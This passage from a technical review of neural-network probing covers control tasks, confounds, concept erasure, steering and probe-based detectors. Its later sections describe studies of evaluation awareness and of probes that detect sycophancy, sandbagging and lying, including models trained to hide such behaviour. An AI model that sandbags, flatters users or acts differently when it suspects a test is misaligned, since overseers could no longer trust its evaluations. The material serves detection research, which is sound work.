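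Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They measured code length in kilobits, using the online code. Sending the labels uncompressed would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
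| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones. This makes sense because a word's random tag is the same in every sentence, while its real tag can vary, and the vector for "love" doesn't encode whether it is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Yet the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long as the code for the real ones, since the probe had to learn the random tags word by word. On these vectors, eight of the ten probe designs were more accurate for the random tags, but the code for the random tags was longer in all ten. The two recurrent layers also ranked consistently by code length over five random seeds, while their order by accuracy changed from seed to seed.

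Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Real tags have the shortest code in the first layer, but selectivity is higher in the second, both in this experiment and in Hewitt and Liang's. Parts of speech are easiest to learn from the first layer, which makes it the better choice for predicting tags. The second layer makes them easiest to learn compared with word identity.

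### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by comparing trained GPT-2 with a version whose weights were all random. They used ordinary probes and a learned prompt, a series of trained vectors placed before the input so that the model itself outputs the tag.

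| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell sharply for every method when the network's weights were random, so it does not depend only on the probe. The two usual checks also give opposite results for the learned prompt. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, but it does best on the random-network check because its accuracy there is barely above the 12.6 percent that comes from always giving the most common tag.

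Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It is still useful for comparing probes on the same representation, as with the linear and neural probes on ELMo. But a difference in selectivity between networks may mean only that word identity is easier to read from one of them.

### Controls matched to a suspected shortcut

Other tasks have shortcuts besides word identity, which was the obvious one for parts of speech. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed controls for position in a text. They had two language models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the activations at each token. They copied each saved vector into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. Each vector's label was whether the second run answered correctly.

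Linear probes predicted the label from the saved vector with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. But vectors from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 just by estimating a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained probes on two kinds of altered labels. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, which tests how well a probe can recover position from the vector. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between vectors and labels.

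| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) | Qwen 2.5 7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Success rates by position thus account for only a small part of the score. The real probes beat the within-position control in all 25 tasks for both models, although the margin was just 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causes. Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all vectors from each question in the same fold, so no probe was trained on part of a chain of reasoning and tested on another part.

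Because these controls preserve position, they rule it out as the main explanation, but they do not rule out other shortcuts. For example, if vectors at numbers succeeded more often than vectors at other words, the real probe could learn this pattern, but shuffling would remove it from the control labels. The probe would then have high selectivity because it detects numbers.

### How a probe absorbs a confound

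The best linear weights, Σ⁻¹c, depend on how the activations vary with each other and with the label, and nothing in them distinguishes a cause from a coincidence. Suppose the target t and a confound q are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree in 95 percent of the training inputs, which is a correlation of ρ = 0.9. One activation equals q exactly. Another equals t plus independent noise with variance σ². Solving Σw = c gives

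weight on the noisy target = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

weight on the confound = ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

Without noise, the target has a weight of 1 and the confound has a weight of 0. With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.16 and 0.76, so the confound has almost five times as much weight as the target. This happens because the confound correlates with the target and, unlike the target's signal, has no noise.

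Held-out data from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the probe scores well there, with an R² of 0.84 and, with Gaussian noise, an accuracy of 95 percent. On inputs where t and q are independent, its R² falls to −0.30 and its accuracy to 50 percent. A probe trained on such inputs would give the confound no weight and reach an R² of 0.5 and an accuracy of 84 percent.

Shrinkage can have the same effect when the layer represents the target without any noise. Let the target lie along a direction with a variance of 0.01 and the confound along one with a variance of 1, with the same correlation of 0.9 and a penalty per example of 0.1. The ridge probe's prediction is then

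0.026 t + 0.80 q

although ignoring q would give a perfect readout. More labels or a smaller penalty would correct this, and so would whitening, which helped with the bird photographs of Holstege and colleagues.

If the target t and the confound q agree in every input, no amount of data from that source can separate them. Without noise, every split of the weight between them gives the same predictions. Ridge regression then sets the split by variance, so in this example the target would contribute 1 percent of the prediction and the confound 99 percent. You also can't tell from the weights which property the probe is reading, because the weights also cancel noise.

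### Reasoning types and their sources

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a perfect confound of this kind. Their question was whether Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 40 layers and 5,120 activations per token, represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 items for each type from a separate benchmark:

- Deduction, from LogiQA 2.0, with questions about the logical consequences of a passage and four answer options.
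- Induction, from ARC-Challenge, with science questions and four answer options.
- Abduction, from αNLI, where the model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

A logistic probe on layer 32, at the last token of the prompt, identified the type with 100 percent accuracy on held-out items in five-fold cross-validation, so the three groups are separable. A control task that gave each item a random label would not have revealed a problem. Held-out accuracy on it would be about 33 percent, for a selectivity of about 67 points.

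Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict the activations from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions and fitted the probe again to what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning is left.

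This conclusion doesn't follow, because the source and the label are the same variable. For each activation, a regression on the source essentially predicts the average over that benchmark's items. Subtracting the prediction gives all three benchmarks an average of about zero. The three reasoning types then have equal averages, so c is about zero and a linear probe has no signal to use. The accuracy would have fallen to chance for any network, even one with a neuron devoted to the type of reasoning.

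Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove genuine signal. Removing only the number of options and the response length would be more informative, but they leave that analysis to future work. Even that could remove genuine signal, since response length may result from how the model reasons.

The paper's other checks are also too weak to support its conclusion. A probe for the source was also 100 percent accurate, but it had to be, because its labels matched those for reasoning type. The reported accuracy of a classifier given only the number of options is 33.3 percent. It should be 66.7 percent, since having two options identifies every abduction item and a guess between the other two types is right half the time. The probe for reasoning type also remained nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.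 Topic and vocabulary could be, because science questions differ greatly from logic passages in both.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type. The closest description matched the intended type for 42.5 percent of items, somewhat above chance. The rate may be this low because the model reasons in much the same way for every type, or because similarity to a hand-written description is a poor measure of reasoning. Steering had no significant effect in a test on at most 15 questions.

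The study shows that a common experimental design cannot support claims about reasoning types. When the examples of each type come from a different benchmark, a perfect probe score could equally mean that the representations encode the reasoning type or that they encode the benchmark.

### Evaluation prompts with format varied separately

A study of evaluation awareness used a more informative design. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use, which matters because a model might behave differently when tested. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, notes that these prompts also differ in format, and varied context and format separately:

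| | Evaluation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Users' requests, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening turns from a dialogue benchmark | Users' requests to a chatbot |

A second language model rewrote the requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For the original comparison, Devbunova used 1,076 prompts of each kind with matched lengths. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from original benchmark questions and original requests, and the paired probe learned from all four groups. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

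| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format in all four rows. Changing a request's format alone nearly always changed its classification. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the prompt's structure mattered more than its style. The results were similar in all ten layers tested, from layer 8 to layer 31.

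At first, the rewriting introduced a confound because the rewriting model filled in answers in some prompts. The standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterward.

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's outputs. Each of the four groups has its own origin, and if the groups form distinct clusters whose centres span three dimensions, a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two. Devbunova describes the dialogue openings as only an approximation of a conversational test.

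The correct answer for a rewritten request is also debatable. Its label, "real use", records where the text came from, which is information Llama doesn't have. A multiple-choice question with four options does look like a test. If the model internally represents it as one, a probe output of "evaluation" matches the model's state even though it is scored as an error. The experiment shows convincingly that the standard probe follows format, but it can't show whether the model itself represents that format as a test.

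### Designs that identify the target

The two studies differ in which combinations of target and confound they include. Let the target t and the confound q again be +1 or −1, and suppose the average activation vector for each combination is

m + tα + qβ

where α is the effect of the target and β that of the confound. If t always equals q, the two class means differ by 2(α + β), and no calculation can split the sum. This is the situation in the reasoning study, with three classes in place of two. A group in which t and q differ makes it possible to solve for α and β separately. With all four groups, equally large, the difference between the class means is exactly 2α, because the confound cancels. The fourth group also provides a check on whether the two effects simply add up.

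The paired probe illustrates why including all combinations is not enough if each comes from a single source. It is better to draw each combination from several sources and leave some of those sources out of training entirely. A probe that has learned to recognise particular sources should then fail on the new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark apply the same logic when they leave out whole countries. For reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues recommend either using benchmarks in which all three types share a format, number of options and vocabulary, or comparing reasoning subtypes within one benchmark such as LogiQA.

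Balancing works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of, while random assignment also covers the others. For example, a researcher could add a sentence announcing a test to a randomly chosen half of a pool of prompts. Topic, length, format and every other property of the original prompts would then be related to the label only by chance. The added sentence would still be a confound, since a probe could react to its words, much as a detector of deception could react to incriminating text. Using many wordings and testing the probe on new ones would make this less likely to explain a high score.

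## Interventions: whether the model uses what a probe reads

Balanced data can show which property a probe reads, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations at some layer, run the remaining layers on the result, and compare the output with the original. The edits to the network's representation of the Othello board were one such experiment.

### Removing a direction and adding one

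One test removes a direction. If u is a vector of length 1, such as a probe's weights divided by their length, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (u · h)u

The edited representations have no component along u, so the probe gives the same output for every input. If the network relied on that component, its performance should fall.

The other test, steering, adds a vector v with a chosen strength α:

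h′ = h + αv

If v represents a plural subject, for example, a language model should start to prefer plural verbs.

Both tests need a control, because almost any change to the activations can disturb the output. Researchers compare removal with deleting the same number of random directions, and steering with adding random vectors of the same length. The removal control is lenient, because directions that separate classes often carry far more variance than a random direction, which in a layer with 768 activations carries on average 1/768 of the total.

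Successful steering doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering acted through "dormant pathways", away from where the information seemed to be stored.

### Predicting directions and writing directions

As in the example of "cat" and "happy", the direction that best predicts a feature (its probe vector) usually differs from the direction along which the network writes it (its representation vector). This matters for both tests. Suppose the target t is +1 or −1 equally often, and an unrelated feature s has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The layer has two activations:

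h₁ = t + s, h₂ = s

A change in t moves only h₁, so the network writes t along (1, 0). The covariance matrix Σ of the activations has rows (1.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01), and their covariance with the target is c = (1, 0). Solving Σw = c gives w = (1, −1). This probe subtracts h₂ from h₁, which cancels s and gives an R² of 1.

Now suppose a researcher wants to raise t from −1 to +1. Either of two edits raises the probe's reading by 2:

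| Vector added | Change in h₁ − h₂ (the probe's reading) | Change in s | Change in h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), along the writing direction | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| (1, −1), along the probe's direction | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The second edit moves s by ten standard deviations, far outside its normal range. It has no effect on the next layer if that layer uses h₁ + h₂, which tracks the target with an R² of 0.96, so a perfect probe can be useless for steering.

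The probe's direction can also be useless for removing the target from the activations. Deleting it turns both activations into t/2 + s, and a newly fitted probe recovers the target from them with an R² of 0.96. Deleting the writing direction leaves (0, s), which contains no information about t. The difference of class means also points along the writing direction here, but it would include part of s if t and s were correlated.

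### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's representations to test which ones it needs to predict words. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for a property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats on what is left until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

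The edits changed BERT's last layer, so only the step that outputs a word came after them. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and without edits BERT predicted it correctly 94 percent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
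| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could predict phrase boundaries well (always guessing the most common answer would score about 59 percent), but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

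BERT may still use phrase boundaries, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may process them in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for removing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret for a different reason. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves only 30. A second control gave the correct labels back to the output step and retrained it. Word accuracy recovered to only 73.8 percent, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

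Later layers can also restore what an edit removes. After INLP deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Since INLP removes only linearly decodable information, the later layers could have rebuilt the tags from what remained.

### Removal that damages other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the problem is using a trained probe to define the concept. They prove that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a correlated feature also separates those examples, giving that feature some weight widens the margin.

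Suppose one activation, m, represents profession and another, g, represents gender, and a classifier uses only the sign of m. If a gender probe gives m and g equal weight, removing its direction changes m to (m − g)/2. For two people with m = 0.5, the new value is −0.25 if g = 1 and 0.75 if g = −1. The classifier now assigns them different professions because of gender, which it ignored before the removal.

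Further rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and enough of them can erase the whole representation. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the useful features as their correlation with the concept rose, until the main classifier performed at chance. A drop in accuracy after removal, which amnesic probing relies on, is therefore weak evidence that the network used the concept.

Ravfogel, one of INLP's developers, conceded in an online comment that such failure cases exist but maintained that the methods work in practice. He added that researchers can try to measure how robust the removed subspace is. A more substantial response is to use a method that doesn't train a probe.

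### Linear concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest edit that removes all linearly decodable information about a concept. For a yes-or-no concept, their formula reduces to

h′ = h − c · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · c)

where μ is the average activation vector, c is the covariance of the activations with the concept and w = Σ⁻¹c contains the weights of the best linear probe. The edit reads the concept along w and subtracts it along c, the writing direction. In the two-activation example, it turns (t + s, s) into (s, s), so only t disappears.

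After the edit, every class has the same average activation vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to zero covariance between activations and labels, and also to no linear predictor having a lower expected loss than the best constant one, for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each input with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. When the class averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output for every class after this replacement, so it can't beat the best constant.

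*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and are whitened.

The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear probes, because classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation is always 0 for one class and is +1 or −1 equally often for the other. Both classes average 0, but squaring the activation identifies the class, and a small neural network used as a probe can learn to do this. Nonlinear modules in the later layers of the probed network could do the same. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

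Even some linear scores can remain informative after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee concerns expected loss, while AUROC measures ranking. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores +1 in 80 percent of cases and −4 in the rest, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.8.

The same paper points out that the guarantee holds over all inputs together but not within each class of another task. For example, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's hit rate differed between women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors.

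LEACE avoids the tilted boundary that Kumar, Tan and Sharma described, but no linear eraser can fully preserve a feature that is correlated with the erased concept. If the correlation is ρ, any readout uncorrelated with the concept can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance, or 19 percent when ρ = 0.9. Fitting the eraser on balanced data would preserve the other feature, but the concept would then remain predictable from that feature in the original data.

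### Amnesic probing with better erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments. It tests INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which removes, for each class, the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after an equal number of random projections in brackets.

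| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random projections did more harm than targeted ones for two of the three properties. INLP used 779 and 765 projections for those properties in a 768-dimensional space, so little of the representation was left to compare. Mean projection and LEACE used at most 45 projections, and their effects clearly exceeded those of random controls. The drop for grammatical relations was between 7 and 15 points with these methods, compared with about 85 with INLP. BERT's output step seems to use these properties, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

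Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer in turn, to prevent later layers from rebuilding it. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method more than doubled the apparent effect. In Pythia-12B, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor using only token frequencies would score, so the edits must have disrupted more than part-of-speech information.

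### Geometric relations in design drawings

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) compares what a probe can read from a model with what the model answers. The study gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings, which included the coordinates of lines and circles but not how they relate. Linear probes assigned each pair of elements one of eight labels, such as parallel, tangent or concentric. The models then had to choose a label for the same pairs without being shown any examples.

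The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on macro-F1, and the models' own answers between 0.028 and 0.344. Guessing would score 0.125. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" for 99.8 percent of pairs. Correcting for such label bias raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so the bias explains only part of the gap.

Steering didn't show that the models use what the probe reads either. In three models, Liang and colleagues added the difference between class means, which should change "no constraint" to "parallel". At the highest strength, at most 7.0 percent of answers changed to "parallel", compared with 0.5 to 8.2 percent for ten random directions of the same length. Both rates are low, so the edits may have been too weak.

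Another experiment tested how the probe's prediction depends on one element's activations. The researchers added noise of a fixed strength to the element's input and kept only the cases in which the prediction changed. They then restored the element's original activations at a single layer. Restoring them at layer 4 recovered the prediction in 75 to 84 percent of these cases. The experiment didn't measure the model's answer, so it can't show that the model uses the relation.

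The gap between probe and model is convincing evidence that decodability doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It is weaker evidence that the models contain a fully computed representation of each relation that they don't use. The main probes learned from thousands of labelled pairs, and decision trees trained on the raw coordinates did about as well, so the probes may have computed part of the geometry themselves.

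With only 400 labelled pairs, the trees reached at most 0.484 while linear probes reached 0.611–0.627, so the activations make the relations easier to learn. Fine-tuning three models on 400 pairs with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, raised their own scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. The fine-tuning may have connected existing information to the output or created new representations, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

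### Function vectors

Nadaf found the opposite mismatch, where steering works even though decoders fail to find the answer. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted steering as successful if more than 10 percent of the answers were correct.

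Nadaf then tried to decode the correct answer from the activations of unsteered prompts, using three decoders:

- The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. It has no trained parameters.
- The tuned lens first corrects each layer's activations to resemble those of the final layer. Nadaf's version could only rescale and shift each activation.
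- The small neural probe has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and Nadaf trained it on the correct answers and tested it on new words.

A decoder succeeded if it ranked the right token in its top ten for at least about 10 percent of examples in some layer. The neural probe also needed a selectivity of at least 0.05, measured against a control trained on shuffled answers. The table sorts the 72 combinations of model and task by the first decoder that succeeded.

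| First successful decoder | Combinations | Of which steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 | 58 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 1 |
| Small neural probe | 5 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 5 |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 made the model output the right capital for 88 percent of countries. The right capital was in the logit lens's top ten for at most 5.6 percent of countries at any layer. The neural probe reached 39.6 percent, so some of the information was present in a form the output matrix couldn't decode.

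The selectivity check overturned six apparent successes, all on the task of naming an object's colour. In each of the six models, the neural probe had the right colour in its top ten for 82 to 88 percent of objects, but the control reached 88 to 99 percent. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe's top ten can include all of them whatever the object is. The logit lens already recovered the colour in three of the models, and the other three make up most of the bottom row of the table.

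For those three, the neural probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. A top-ten list with room for every colour can't show whether the activations identify the right one. The probe also missed answers that the logit lens could read. For plurals in the base version of Gemma-2, the logit lens succeeded for 80 percent of words and the neural probe for none, probably because the probe had to output words that were not in its training data.

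Nadaf's comparison also doesn't include a linear probe trained on the answers. The logit lens tests only one linear map, so its failure doesn't rule out linear decodability. The decoders may also fail because they test for the answer, while a function vector specifies the task, such as "name the capital". Such a vector can work before the model has retrieved the capital. Nadaf favours this interpretation because passing the vectors themselves through the output matrix gives mostly irrelevant tokens.

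This would also explain an apparent conflict with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). Billa steered towards a particular answer, using the difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe was more than 93 percent accurate in every layer, but steering had no effect in the early layers and worked mainly in late layers, where the logit lens could read the answer. Across 24 concept pairs, the highest logit-lens accuracy in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model.

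Billa's vectors point towards an answer, so they work where the output matrix can turn them into the right token. Nadaf's seem to start a computation, so they work best in early layers, while enough layers remain to carry it out. The most direct check of this explanation would be to test both kinds of vector on the same task, which neither study did.

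## Probes as detectors on realistic and changed inputs

A detector only has to predict well, but its inputs in real use usually differ from those used to test it. Many ordinary texts contain no evidence about the property it is meant to detect, others contain evidence in an unfamiliar form, and the network may also change.

### Texts without evidence

Researchers often look for social bias by training a probe to tell which group a sentence mentions, using matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) explains why a probe can be perfect on such pairs and look weak on ordinary text. In the paper's model, only a fraction α of texts contain a demographic marker such as "he" or "she". The activations of marked texts form two Gaussian clusters, one per group, with the same covariance matrix. The separation s is the distance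 between the cluster centres, in standard deviations, along the direction that best separates them. The activations of the remaining, neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between the other two and are unrelated to the texts' labels.

AUROC compares a random positive text with a random negative one, so its value is a sum over three cases. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

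- Both texts are marked, with probability α². Their scores differ by s on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so the order is right with probability Φ(s/√2).
- Exactly one text is marked, with probability 2α(1−α). The average difference is only s/2, which gives Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither text is marked, with probability (1−α)². The order is then right half the time.

The best achievable AUROC is therefore

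α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

With s = 8 and α = 0.3, this is 0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.75. On matched pairs, where α = 1, the same representation gives 1.000. Increasing s further hardly helps when α = 0.3, because the limit for infinite s is 0.755. We can infer little about s from a perfect score on matched pairs, since any value above 4 gives at least 0.997.

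Nonlinear probes can't exceed this maximum either, because in this model the odds that a text is positive always rise with the best linear score. The shortfall comes from missing information about the label, not from approximation bias.

Hai and Li tested the formula on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with gender, race, religion and age as the targets. For each target, they generated 340 matched pairs from templates, and neutral sentences about "a person" or "an individual". The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on the pairs for all 24 combinations of model and target. With 300 texts and α = 0.3, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the maximum of about 0.75. They estimated s once from the pairs and used it to predict the AUROC at nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

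This test is less realistic than it may seem because Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels. No probe could predict those labels, so most of the drop follows arithmetically from including them. The experiment does show that the marked texts are separated about as well as the formula requires, and that probes trained on 300 texts come fairly close to the maximum. Small neural networks and another nonlinear method usually did worse than linear probes.

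The assumption about neutral text is the most doubtful. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences ranked unmarked sentences about professions by each profession's gender stereotype, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. If the true labels follow such stereotypes, "neutral" texts contain evidence about those labels. In a test where the labels of neutral texts matched the stereotype 75 percent of the time, the AUROC at small α levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. Hai and Li also acknowledge that detecting demographic markers provides information about representations but does not measure harm.

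### How many texts a test needs

A low AUROC on a small sample can be mere chance. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on held-out texts averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. To detect a signal with a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a signal that exists), the true AUROC has to exceed 0.5 by about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations, which means an AUROC of at least 0.644.

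For a total of n texts, Hai and Li turn this condition into a threshold for the fraction of marked texts:

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n)

With n = 100 and s = 8, this shortcut gives a threshold of about 6 percent, but it holds only for weak signals, for which AUROC grows in proportion to s. At s = 8, AUROC has already levelled off. If 6 percent of the texts are marked, the full formula gives an AUROC of 0.56, and the test would detect the signal about 28 percent of the time. Solving the full formula for 80 percent power gives a threshold of about 16 percent. Hai and Li note that the threshold stops depending on s once s exceeds about 6.

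Detecting a signal that is present in 6 percent of texts would take about 610 held-out texts, or about 1,200 with the correction for scores pooled from cross-validation. Both numbers assume the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed the fraction of texts with the signal to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. A score near 0.5 on 100 mostly neutral texts is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish the groups.

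### Curved representations

Hai and Li also calculate how curvature can limit a linear probe. Suppose the two clusters lie on a sphere, much as the weekdays lie on a circle. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which can't exceed the sphere's diameter, however the distance along the surface is measured. A sphere of curvature κ has radius 1/√κ, so for small clusters the AUROC is at most about

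Φ(√2 / (√κ σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the line between the clusters. With κ = 4 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.92.

The paper's simulations don't support its abstract's claim that this ceiling is specific to linear probes. When the noise was equally strong in all directions, nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, and neither did a detector that was given the exact sphere. Hai and Li also didn't measure σ in the language models, so there is no evidence yet that curvature limits real bias probes.

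### Evidence in the wording

When a model lies, the text may contain obvious evidence, such as an instruction to lie or a passage where the model discusses lying. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, tested how well probes detect bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) without such evidence. Removing the revealing tokens, for example from system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

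The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probe AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Much of the original performance therefore came from evidence that a text-reading monitor could also have used. This weakens the case for using probes to catch hidden behaviour, although a probe trained on other examples might still find a trace of it in the activations.

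*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing highly predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probes scored the benign prompt as more malicious in almost every pair of one malicious and one benign prompt, so the altered prompts must still have contained strong cues that pointed to the wrong label.

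A fairer test uses prompts whose wording is misleading for both a probe and a text classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which contrasts safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful questions that use the same words. Logistic probes on four language models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on prompt types left out of training. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached 0.73.

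On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier's fell to 0.64, so for one model the probe's advantage was only 0.03. The probes detect some information beyond the prompts' wording, but how much depends on the test set.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) also found a mixture. Its probes predicted three properties of the capabilities a request calls for. In Llama 3.1 8B, they got all three right for 94 percent of ordinary requests and 60 percent of requests with misleading words. On the same requests, a word-count classifier's accuracy fell from 83 to 39 percent. Lee and Kondor report that word-count classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks but much worse when the test leaves out familiar keywords. A probe's advantage over such a classifier is therefore more useful than the probe's score alone.

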